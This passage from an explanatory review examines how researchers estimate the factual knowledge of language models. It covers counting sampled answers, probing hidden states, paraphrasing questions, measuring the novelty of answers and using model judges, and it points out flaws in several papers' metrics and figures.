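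DeepSeek named only 148 different theorems, even though the prompt asked for variety and for rare theorems. Fewer requests can't explain the low total, because the Pythagorean theorem appears 29,999 times in its answers, so it must have received close to the full 30,000 requests. DeepSeek gave nearly the same list each time, perhaps partly because post-training narrowed its answers.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They asked each model 1,000 times to invent a job that a language model might dream of having. The task requires no particular facts, but DeepSeek produced only seven distinct jobs and Gemini three, while the small Llama produced 770. DeepSeek and Gemini also named few theorems, and those low theorem counts probably reflect repetition more than ignorance. Claude fits the pattern less well, because it gave 133 distinct jobs but named more distinct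 uses for language models than any other model.

The estimates also depend on the prompt and sampling settings, even though these don't add any theorems to the model's parameters. Li and colleagues obtained higher totals at a temperature of 1 than at 0.7, and higher still without nucleus sampling. Clearer instructions and longer requested lists also raised the totals. KnowSum estimates how many different correct answers a particular prompt and sampling setting would eventually produce, and tests support its estimates only over a short range.

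A count of names can also overstate knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that naming a theorem is not the same as understanding it. The check also accepted some items that are not theorems, such as "List of Theorems", which appears 574 times and is among Mistral's most frequent valid answers.

### Ranking answers that a model does not give

Gekhman and colleagues avoid counting what a model says. In *Inside-Out*, they define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They collect candidate answers to a question, score each one, and pair every right candidate with every wrong one. The measure is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

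K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The measure K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. K depends on how the researcher scores the answers, so the same model can have one K for its outputs and another for its internal activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any score based on its outputs.

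They used three output scores: the model's probability of generating the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and P(True). For the internal score, they used their probe, a classifier that uses the model's hidden state after the question and a candidate answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right.

The three models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The candidates for each question were the 1,000 sampled answers plus the one from greedy decoding. For 64% of questions, these did not include the reference answer, so Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand. A separate model judged which candidates were right. Its estimated accuracy was above 99%, based on a check of 1,080 of its judgments against human labels.

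The probe had a higher K than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge may depend on how developers build and train a model.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples. The share fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required that no wording of the right answer appear in the samples and that the model give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

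The model would answer more questions correctly if it could produce the reference answers missing from its samples. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%, and adding the missing reference answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma's candidates scored. Gekhman and colleagues count both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" as right.

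| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

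Gemma usually answers "BMW" and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranks both right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones. The case is less striking because Gemma did sometimes answer "Volvo", and because a random order would put the two right answers on top one time in 15. Although the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, it gave that answer a probability below one half, so it did not classify it as right.

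Luck is a weaker explanation for questions with more candidates. The spouse questions had roughly 200 or more distinct candidates on average, so a random order would rarely put the right one first.

### Whether the probe detects knowledge or plausibility

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn to detect a feature that usually accompanies right answers rather than correctness itself. Gekhman and colleagues were concerned that their probe would learn how probable the model finds an answer. If they had trained it on right answers and made-up wrong ones, the wrong ones would often have been improbable as well as false.

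They therefore trained the probe on questions, separate from the test questions, that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They used that answer as the right example, and for the wrong one they sampled the same model at a temperature of 2 until it made a mistake. This makes the wrong answers more plausible, but the right example is still always the greedy answer, which will usually be more probable than the mistake, so the probe could still have learnt something about probability.

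The probability that the model gives an answer cannot alone explain the main result. A probe that had learnt only this probability would rank never-sampled answers near the bottom, but the actual probe ranked one first in 9% of questions.

A probe might also favour an answer because it is broadly plausible, and this is harder to rule out. A model that has never read about the Volvo B58 could sensibly guess from the name that its maker is Volvo Buses. A probe might likewise favour Danish names for a question about a Danish author's spouse. Such associations are a kind of knowledge, but a model can have them without knowing the particular fact in question.

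In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured how much of a probe's success can come from plausibility. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. They trained probes on the model's hidden states with the original premises, with no premises, and with premises from a different problem.

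| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All conclusions, with their own premises | 0.962 |
| All conclusions, with another problem's premises | 0.828 |
| All conclusions, without premises | 0.817 |
| Conclusions with two roles swapped, with their own premises | 0.915 |
| Conclusions with two roles swapped, without premises | 0.592 |

A model that has not seen the premises cannot tell whether a conclusion follows from them, so the score of 0.817 must come from how plausible the conclusion sounds. When the false conclusion used the same words as the true one but swapped two roles, plausibility helped much less, but the probe with access to the premises still did well. The probe therefore detected both plausibility and validity.

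These figures come from logic problems, so they don't measure how much of the gap in *Inside-Out* comes from plausibility, but the same control would work there. A researcher could train a probe on the candidate names without the question, or replace "Volvo B58" with the name of another Volvo vehicle and see whether the ranking changes.

Villuri and colleagues also found that probes may add little when a model writes longer answers. A classifier that used ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, matched or beat the probes at predicting which answers were right. The models they tested often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which offer fewer such clues.

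A probe can also succeed without using anything specific to the model it reads. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from the end of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. They compared the model's own states with those of other models that had read the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could use signs of one model's success to predict another's.

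Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own states now predicted its success about 5% better, for all three models and all three datasets, but on mathematical problems they still gave no advantage. This is evidence that a model's activations contain some information about its own memory, although the effect is modest. The probes read the question without a candidate answer, so they predict whether the model will succeed, not which answer is right.

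*Inside-Out* gives good evidence that a probe of the model's activations ranks answers better than the model's outputs do. It gives weaker evidence that the model has stored each fact for which the probe ranks the right answer first.

### Recognising answers without producing them

Some of the knowledge missing from a model's answers can be found without a probe, by asking the model to judge candidate answers. In every test by Gekhman and colleagues, P(True) ranked answers better than the probability of generating them did. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 similarly confirmed some answers that it had not listed. The probe's 40% advantage is in addition to this gap between judging and producing answers, because it is measured against P(True), the best output score.

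Multiple-choice questions show a similar gap. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes trained to pick the right option from models' hidden states were right more often than the models themselves. Other probes predicted which option the model would choose, often with over 90% accuracy. The hidden states thus contained signs of both the right option and the one the model was about to pick, even when these differed.

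Recognition tests need to include wrong answers as well as right ones. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions that Villuri and colleagues showed it, although half were false. A researcher who showed it only the true ones would have concluded that it recognised every one. Similarly, a model that agrees that the numbat is unique to Australia gives useful evidence only if it also rejects the same claim about the echidna.

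Villuri and colleagues found that although the model always answered "yes", its logits helped distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. The logit for "yes" was always higher than the logit for "no", but the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off for this difference from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. The probe scored 0.964, so most of what it found was already in the logits. For an eight-billion-parameter model, its advantage over the logits was only 0.008.

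Villuri and colleagues conclude that much so-called hidden knowledge is only the result of a badly placed cut-off. This explanation does not carry over directly to *Inside-Out*, because K depends on the order of the answers, which stays the same if P(True) is too high for every candidate by the same amount. Overly high scores can still matter when they bunch together near the top, because the definition of K counts a tie as a failure. For example, "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both had a P(True) of 0.980.

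### Why extrapolation misses these answers

The never-sampled answers in *Inside-Out* show a limit of KnowSum that more data would not easily fix. KnowSum infers unseen answers from those that appear once or a few times, but an answer with a probability of nearly zero almost never appears even once, however well the model could recognise it.

Suppose a model has stored 10,000 obscure theorems, each with a one in 10 billion chance of being the next theorem it names. Asking it for 20 theorems 30,000 times would produce 600,000 answers, in which these obscure theorems would appear an expected 0.6 times in total. The sample would probably contain at most one of them, so the estimate would hardly change if the model had never learnt them. Another 60 million answers (t = 100) would reveal only about 60 of the 10,000.

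A perfect version of KnowSum would count the answers that further sampling could reach, while Gekhman and colleagues describe answers that sampling practically never reaches. A low estimate from KnowSum is therefore no evidence that a model lacks other facts. Researchers also cannot add KnowSum's estimate to the figure from *Inside-Out*, because *Inside-Out* tests answers that someone already has and cannot count answers that no one has thought to try.

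### Facts that surface only under some phrasings

Both methods keep the prompt fixed, but a different prompt can bring out an answer that repeated sampling misses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested this on trivia and other factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered incorrectly. They rephrased each question without adding hints, and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. They called the original error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, and a confabulation if every version produced a confident wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for errors that change from one sample to the next.

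The table shows how the errors divided when Kim and colleagues used ten variants of each question.

| Result across the variants | Models told only to answer | One instruction also allowed "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 62% | 64% |
| No right answer, but some expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |
| Confident wrong answers every time | 36% | 4% |

For more than 60% of the errors, a different version of the prompt was enough to get the right answer. But the successful versions could be rare. When Kim and colleagues tried 30 paraphrases of each question, the median success rate on questions the models could sometimes answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama.

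Some of these successes may be lucky guesses. A guess with a 5% chance of being right will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not, on average, make the right answer more probable, which suggests that they contained no hints. But this check does not show that the model knew the answer when a paraphrase produced it.

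The remaining errors are also uncertain evidence of ignorance. Most questions' classifications stopped changing after about ten paraphrases, but another paraphrase can always turn a failure into a success, and never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of errors that no variant corrected as an upper limit on the knowledge that prompts cannot reach. When the models could say "I don't know", they expressed uncertainty instead of making most of these errors. That fits a gap in knowledge better than it fits knowledge that the wrong phrasing concealed.

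Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the source text with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. They tested whether one style of question is harder on average, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that wording affects which questions a model answers correctly. If a model correctly answers 50 of 100 questions in one wording and the other 50 in the other wording, the averages are the same even though the wording decides the result for every question.

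### Facts stored but not recalled

When no phrasing of a question gets the right answer, Calderon and colleagues' separate test for encoding can help show whether the model has stored the fact at all. They found that larger models store more facts but do not always recall them better. As Google's Gemma 3 grew from one to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that it neither encoded nor knew fell from 85% to 23%. Failures to recall encoded facts became more common, peaking within the family at 40% when the models could not reason before answering.

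Gemini 3 Pro had more trouble recalling rare facts than encoding them. It encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% from the least visited. If the same holds for lists, a model could leave out the numbat more often than the koala even when it has encoded both.

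The definitions exaggerate this difference between storage and recall, because encoding requires success on only one of two tests, while knowing requires success on all four questions. If a model had a 90% chance of success on each test and question, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of facts but know only 66%, even though all were equally hard. Real results on related questions are not independent, but some of the gap must come from requiring only one success for encoding and four for knowing.

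The effect of reasoning is stronger evidence that models store facts they cannot immediately recall. When Calderon and colleagues let reasoning models think before answering, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but previously failed to recall, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning also made the right answers more consistent across repeated samples, so the gain did not come from more varied guesses. Some of the gain could still come from working out the answer from other facts, although the questions did not require several steps.

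Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues likewise found in *Thinking to Recall* (2026) that reasoning can help a model correctly answer simple factual questions that it would otherwise have almost no chance of getting right. However, an invented fact in the reasoning makes a wrong final answer more likely.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concluded that the models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. A model may therefore have stored an answer that it fails to give even after reasoning.

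## Whether an answer is new

Researchers who collect many answers from a model have to decide which ones are new. KnowSum's estimates depend on how many theorems appear only once, and Wen and colleagues credit LLaMA with finding an answer only if GPT-4 has not already given it. A program can miscount answers by treating "Moskva" and "Moscow" as two capitals, or by merging two different lighthouses with similar names.

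### Matching words and matching answers

BLEU, a 2002 metric for scoring machine translations, measures how much of one text's wording also occurs in another. BLEU-1 compares single words, and BLEU-4 compares runs of up to four words. Wen and colleagues used BLEU to compare LLaMA's lists with GPT-4's, so a lower score means the lists share less wording.

Word overlap is a poor way to tell whether two answers are the same. LLaMA's answer was Monhegan Island Light and GPT-4's was Sand Island Light, which are different lighthouses even though two of the three words match. "Moskva" and "Moscow" have no word in common but are names for the same city.

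Standard BLEU also penalises a text that is shorter than the one it is compared with. If a 20-word list copies every word from an 80-word list, the penalty multiplies its score by e^(1 − 80/20), or about 0.05, so the copy looks almost entirely new. LLaMA's printed lists have 18 to 20 answers, while GPT-4's have 67 to 97. Wen and colleagues do not state whether they applied the penalty.

Their other measure, the answer overlap rate (AOR), avoids this problem because it depends only on the length of the new list:

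AOR = (answers in the new list that repeat the reference list) / (all answers in the new list)

Before comparing answers, the program makes them lowercase and singular, so "Carrots" matches "carrot". In LLaMA's list of 18 foods rich in vitamin A but low in fat, only carrots and spinach match an answer from GPT-4, which gives an AOR of 0.11. A human reader would also match "Collards" with GPT-4's "Collard Greens" and "Bell peppers" with its "Red Bell Peppers", which doubles the AOR to 0.22. "Fresh herbs like basil, parsley and dill" is harder to classify, because GPT-4 listed parsley but not the other two.

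AOR does not detect repeats within the new list. LLaMA gave both "Liver" and "Meat such as beef liver", and both count as new because neither was on GPT-4's list. A list that named liver 18 times would have a perfect AOR of 0.

The definition of AOR is unclear because Wen and colleagues say that it compares whole answers but also describe it as a proportion of words. None of LLaMA's 18 lighthouses matches a whole answer from GPT-4, yet every name shares at least one word with GPT-4's list, even if that word is only "Light" or "Lighthouse". Matching whole answers gives an AOR between 0 and 0.11 for the three printed examples, far below the reported average of 0.326. The examples may have unusually low overlap, or the program may have counted words instead of whole answers.

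### Repeats in GPT-4's own list

GPT-4's list of 78 foods contains seven that appear twice. The table shows which of these repeats a program would find after making every answer lowercase and singular.

| First appearance | Second appearance | Match found? |
|---|---|---|
| Cantaloupe (10th) | Cantaloupes (62nd) | Yes |
| Papaya (14th) | Papayas (68th) | Yes |
| Honeydew Melon (20th) | Honeydew melon (66th) | Yes |
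| Guava (30th) | Guavas (67th) | Yes |
| Raspberries (46th) | Raspberry (74th) | Yes |
| Kiwi (19th) | Kiwi fruit (70th) | No |
| Passionfruit (52nd) | Passion fruit (69th) | No |

The list therefore has 78 answers as printed, 73 after the program removes the matches it can find, and 71 after a reader removes the other two. The total falls to 70 if pink grapefruit counts as the same answer as grapefruit, and to 69 if "pawpaw" also means papaya, as it does in some countries.

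Seven of the 20 answers labelled ambiguous are repeats, so at most 13 are new foods. If other lists contain similar repeats, GPT-4 averaged fewer than the reported 52 different answers per question.

### How much the suppression helps

Wen and colleagues compared several ways of getting new answers on 200 randomly chosen questions. In the simplest, they only prompted LLaMA for more answers. In another, which they call masking, they lowered the scores of the first tokens of GPT-4's answers. Their full method also lowered the scores of tokens with similar meanings. They also showed GPT-4 its own answers and asked it for more, but did not calculate exact match or F1 for this test.

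| Method | AOR | BLEU-1 | "Exact match" | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked for more | 0.535 | 0.267 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B, prompting only | 0.490 | 0.252 | 0.300 | 0.461 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, masking | 0.342 | 0.185 | 0.458 | 0.570 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, masking | 0.344 | 0.189 | 0.470 | 0.587 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, full method | 0.326 | 0.181 | 0.481 | 0.587 |

Most of the improvement comes from masking. Replacing GPT-4 with LLaMA lowered AOR by 0.045, and masking lowered it by another 0.146. Suppressing similar tokens lowered it by only 0.018, or about a third of one answer in a list of 20. F1 did not improve between masking and the full method.

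Wen and colleagues ran no significance test, so the small differences could be due to chance. They explain that people must check their results, which makes repeating the experiment expensive. But a program can calculate AOR and BLEU, so they could have repeated at least that part of the comparison with new random samples from LLaMA.

The suppression strength, λ, mattered more than the step that catches similar tokens. AOR was 0.419 at λ = 60, 0.352 at 70 and 0.326 at 80. At 70, the full method did slightly worse than masking, so it had an advantage only at 80, the highest value reported. AOR might have fallen further above 80, but the paper gives no results there.

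In one sentence, they mistakenly write that they strengthened the intervention by lowering λ. A higher λ means stronger suppression, as the results confirm.

### An unusual meaning of "exact match"

In most question-answering tests, exact match is the share of questions for which a model's answer is identical to the reference answer. Wen and colleagues use the name for a different measure:

"exact match" = (confirmed ambiguous answers in the response) / (all answers in the response)

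Human annotators confirmed which answers were ambiguous. An ambiguous answer can be false, for example if LLaMA names a lighthouse that doesn't exist and GPT-4 treats it as real. The score of 0.481 therefore means that about 48% of LLaMA's answers lay beyond GPT-4's knowledge boundary as Wen and colleagues define it, not that 48% were correct.

Repeated answers lower this score, so it partly measures the same thing as AOR. If none of the repeats count as ambiguous, dividing the score by 1 − AOR gives a rough estimate of the share of new answers that were ambiguous. The estimate is 59% for prompting alone, 72% for masking and 71% for the full method. The full method's small lead over masking in "exact match" therefore seems to come from fewer repeats rather than from a higher share of ambiguous new answers.

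F1 compares the words in the confirmed ambiguous answers with the words in the whole response. Because the confirmed answers come from that same response, all their words appear in it and recall is always 1. If P is the share of the response's words that belong to confirmed answers, then

F1 = 2P / (1 + P)

F1 is therefore close to a word-based version of "exact match". Neither score measures how many answers LLaMA missed that were also missing from GPT-4's list.

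### Grouping answers by meaning

Answers are easier to match when they are limited to a single word. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 models this way, but the limit would exclude the names of most lighthouses and theorems. For longer answers, a program has to check whether two responses mean the same thing. The entailment test used for semantic entropy can treat two correct answers as different when they differ only in detail.

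In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) used a more practical rule, counting two responses as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They applied it to 1,100 prompts with many acceptable responses, such as "List a capital city in Africa" and "Tell me a riddle". They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs they had labelled themselves, because BLEU and two other standard measures of text similarity did not agree well with human judgments of which responses were different.

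On 100 further pairs, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix. Such errors add up when a program groups many answers. The program compares each new response with one random member of every existing group and adds it to the first group that matches. If the classifier wrongly matched 20% of pairs that differ, and its errors were independent, ten different answers would form only about 5.5 groups on average.

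The benchmark's first score, Distinct, is the number of groups among k responses:

distinctₖ = number of different groups among responses 1 to k

The second score, Utility, also considers quality. It assumes that a user reads responses one at a time and asks for another with probability p, called the user's patience. Later responses count for less because the user may never see them, and a repeat counts for nothing:

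utilityₖ = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of response i, and newᵢ is 1 if the response starts a new group and 0 otherwise. The fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as the quality scores.

Suppose p is 0.8 and a model gives the answers A, A, B and C, worth 10, 10, 5 and 0.

| Response | Weight | New? | Quality | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
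| A | 1 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| A | 0.8 | No | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0.64 | Yes | 5 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.512 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 13.2. Multiplying by 0.2 / (1 − 0.8⁴), or about 0.339, gives a Utility of about 4.5. Distinct counts A, B and C equally, even though C is worthless, so it is 3. Utility also depends on the order of the answers. The same answers in the order A, B, C, A would score about 4.7.

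### What NoveltyBench found

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models with a patience of 0.8 and ten independent responses per prompt. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Distinct | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
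| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The NoveltyBench website shows the same Utility scores, but every Distinct score is exactly 1 higher than in the paper.

Larger models often gave less varied responses than smaller ones from the same family, though the 405-billion-parameter Llama gave more varied responses than the 70-billion-parameter one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Utility was barely higher than the 2.24 a model would get by repeating one perfect response ten times.

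Low Distinct scores do not show that a model has run out of answers. When asked five times to name a Fields Medal winner, GPT-4o said Maryam Mirzakhani four times and Terence Tao once. In another test, Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier responses in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro then gave about as many distinct responses as a group of eight people given the same prompts.

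Changing the prompt can also raise the score without the model learning anything. Misaki and Akiba tested DeepSeek-R1 on NoveltyBench's 1,000 prompts from real users, with eight responses to each. Their random-string prompt raised Distinct from 3.39 to 5.25 and Utility from 4.08 to 4.86, even though the original prompt already asked for variety.

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave less varied answers in structured formats such as JSON, which programs can read easily, than in ordinary prose. A researcher who requests JSON to make answers easier to compare may therefore get fewer distinct answers.

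New answers may also come from information added to the prompt. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, searched the web for random nouns and gave models a network of ideas built from the results. This raised GPT-4o-mini's Distinct score from 2.65 to 3.41. Such a gain is hard to interpret in a study of a model's knowledge because some of the new material may come from the web pages.

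### New within a list or across lists

AOR compares one list with another, while Distinct compares separate responses to the same prompt. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, studied a test that asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. GPT-5.4 had the highest score because the words within each list differed widely, but it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

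None of the four word tests that Schapiro and colleagues examined significantly predicted how much a model's repeated responses to the same prompt would vary. To learn how many Australian animals a model can name, a researcher therefore needs to combine all its lists and count the different animals. High average variety within each list would not be enough, because every list could contain the same ten animals.

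### Scores that react to wording

Grouping by meaning is supposed to ignore differences in wording, but *GENIE* (2026) found that NoveltyBench's classifier does not always do so. In the experiment, a model produced edited versions of 100 stories written by language models. Some versions changed one feature of a story, such as its plot or setting, and others paraphrased the story without changing its content. A good measure of new content should react to the first kind of edit and ignore the second.

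The table shows how much several measures changed, in Cohen's d (the average change divided by the standard deviation). Compression ratio measures how much a file-compression program can shrink the texts, since repeated wording takes up less space. Creativity Index identifies word sequences that are absent from a reference collection. Cosine distance compares numerical representations of whole texts.

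| Measure | New plot | New setting | Paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench's classifier | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Compression ratio | 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| Creativity Index | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Cosine distance | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Three of the measures changed more for a paraphrase than for a new plot or setting. Cosine distance changed more for a paraphrase than for a new plot, but its change for paraphrases was small enough to pass the paper's test for no meaningful difference.

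Paraphrasing hardly changed the scores from GENIE, the measure the paper proposes. GENIE has a language model write questions about a story, such as where it takes place, and compares the answers for that story with the answers for a large set of other stories. It can therefore rate two stories as similar even if they share few words.

These results are more of a concern for long responses than for lists of names. *GENIE* tested only stories, and NoveltyBench's classifier was trained mostly on much shorter texts. A one-word answer leaves little room for paraphrase, but the same problem could arise if a model adds a different explanation each time it names the koala.

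### Why novelty alone rewards nonsense

Wen and colleagues did not report an AOR for the scrambled text that GPT-4 wrote at a high temperature. Random strings would rarely match any real answer, so the text's AOR and BLEU scores could be close to zero. Such scores would be better than those of any method in their comparison, even though the text contained no usable answers.

The same problem affects more careful measures. *GENIE* notes that completely incoherent stories can get artificially high novelty scores, so the experiment removed stories that another model rated as too incoherent. For the test with ten different nouns, Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that doesn't understand any of the words and only picks ones whose numerical representations are far apart. It scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models.

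NoveltyBench's Utility score gives some protection against rewarding nonsense. Ten different pieces of nonsense would have the maximum Distinct score of 10 but a Utility of only 1, the lowest possible quality. This helps explain why Llama 3.2 1B ranked first of the 20 models on Distinct but 15th on Utility.

However, the quality scores come from a reward model, a program trained to predict which responses people prefer. People can prefer a fluent false answer if they don't know it is false, so Utility cannot replace fact-checking. Seventeen of LLaMA's 20 answers to the question about capitals with more than two official languages were not on GPT-4's list. They included Malabo, which is correct, but also Toronto, Hong Kong and São Paulo, which are not national capitals. All four count equally toward LLaMA's AOR score.

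## Whether an answer is true

After removing repeats, a researcher still has to determine which new answers are right. Paying experts to check every obscure answer would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used two language models as judges.

### Two verdicts on each answer

In self-evaluation, GPT-4 judges from memory whether an answer belongs to the set that the question describes, for example whether kale is a vegetable high in protein. The prompt includes worked examples and the offer of a $100 tip for a correct judgment. In retrieval-based evaluation, Microsoft's assistant Copilot makes the same judgment, but has to search the internet for credible information first.

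Both judges label an answer correct if reliable sources support it, incorrect if they contradict it, and unverifiable if the available information doesn't settle it. If their labels differ, Copilot's label counts.

Wen and colleagues also hired 11 annotators with master's degrees to review Copilot's responses, check its references and decide whether each answer was true. However, they describe this review only for the "exact match" and F1 scores, which cover 200 questions. GPT-4 gave roughly 12,400 late answers (about 13 for each of 953 questions), so Copilot alone probably judged most of them.

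Human review is also a weak check if the reviewers see the verdict first. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three annotators reviewed a language model's verdicts on claims from 100 responses. They agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts, but the third annotator matched the other two only about as often as expected by chance. The paper therefore treats the review as a limited check. Wen and colleagues do not report how often their annotators overruled Copilot.

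The two judges are not fully independent either, because Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models at the time. If GPT-4 has learnt a misconception that is also common on the web, both judges may accept the same wrong answer.

### GPT-4's late answers

The table shows how the two verdicts compare for the last quarter of GPT-4's lists.

| Copilot's verdict | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: incorrect | GPT-4: unverifiable | Total |
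|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47.77% | 9.30% | 2.78% | 59.85% |
| Incorrect | 8.37% | 20.98% | 2.25% | 31.60% |
| Unverifiable | 3.73% | 3.30% | 1.52% | 8.55% |

Copilot judged 59.85% of these answers correct and the rest incorrect or unverifiable. GPT-4's evaluations matched Copilot's for 70.27% of the answers. Accepting every answer would have matched for 59.85%, so self-evaluation helped moderately. GPT-4 rejected about two thirds of the incorrect answers it had listed.

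The cells where the two judges disagree add up to 29.73%, but Wen and colleagues report 28.47% with the table and 28.77% in their introduction. Since the nine cells add up to 100%, the mistake is probably in the reported totals.

Wen and colleagues' definition of a wrong evaluation matters more than this slip. One judge called an answer correct and the other called it incorrect in only 17.67% of cases. In the other 12.06% where the judges disagreed, one of them called the answer unverifiable. If GPT-4 has no internet access and replies that it cannot verify a true answer, it correctly reports a gap in its knowledge, but Wen and colleagues count this as an inaccurate evaluation.

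They also report that 82.90% of questions had at least one incorrect or unverifiable answer. If every late answer had the same 40.15% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the figure for 13 answers would be

1 − 0.5985¹³ ≈ 99.9%

The lower figure suggests that faulty answers cluster in certain questions. About 17% of questions had no faulty answers, and the rest would average about six faulty answers in every 13. Some of the faultless lists may have been short, but faulty answers should also cluster when some questions have far more right answers than others. GPT-4 can name dozens of films about historical events without running out, whereas few capitals have more than two official languages, so most languages late in a list for one capital will be wrong. The overall error rate therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

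### LLaMA's new answers

The results for LLaMA's answers look very different.

| Copilot's verdict | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: incorrect | GPT-4: unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.54% | 23.97% | 13.61% | 75.12% |
| Incorrect | 9.53% | 0.04% | 11.31% | 20.88% |
| Unverifiable | 0.83% | 3.18% | 0.00% | 4.01% |

Copilot judged 75.12% of these answers correct. When asked, GPT-4 accepted half of those (37.54% of all the answers), so it could recognise them even though it had not listed them. It accepted about 80% of the correct answers from the end of its own lists.

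The table containing the 75.12% figure probably includes only answers that Wen and colleagues had already classified as beyond GPT-4's knowledge boundary. The paper does not state this, but its figures are strong evidence for it. If so, the 75.12% is not LLaMA's overall accuracy and does not show that LLaMA is more reliable than GPT-4.

A new answer from LLaMA falls into one of the categories if it is correct or if GPT-4 misjudges it. The categories leave out only incorrect answers that GPT-4 also calls incorrect and unverifiable answers that it also calls unverifiable. In the table, those two cells contain 0.04% and 0.00% for LLaMA's new answers, and 20.98% and 1.52% for GPT-4's own late answers. If the table covered all of LLaMA's new answers, GPT-4 would have caught most of its own errors but almost none of LLaMA's.

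The paper's other results support this inference. Wen and colleagues call the answers in the table "ambiguous" and report elsewhere that nearly 50% of LLaMA's answers lay beyond GPT-4's boundary, which is consistent with the "exact match" score of 0.481. The overlap rate was 0.326, so about 67% of LLaMA's answers were new. If the table covered all the new answers, nearly all of them would be ambiguous, and the "exact match" score would be about 0.67.

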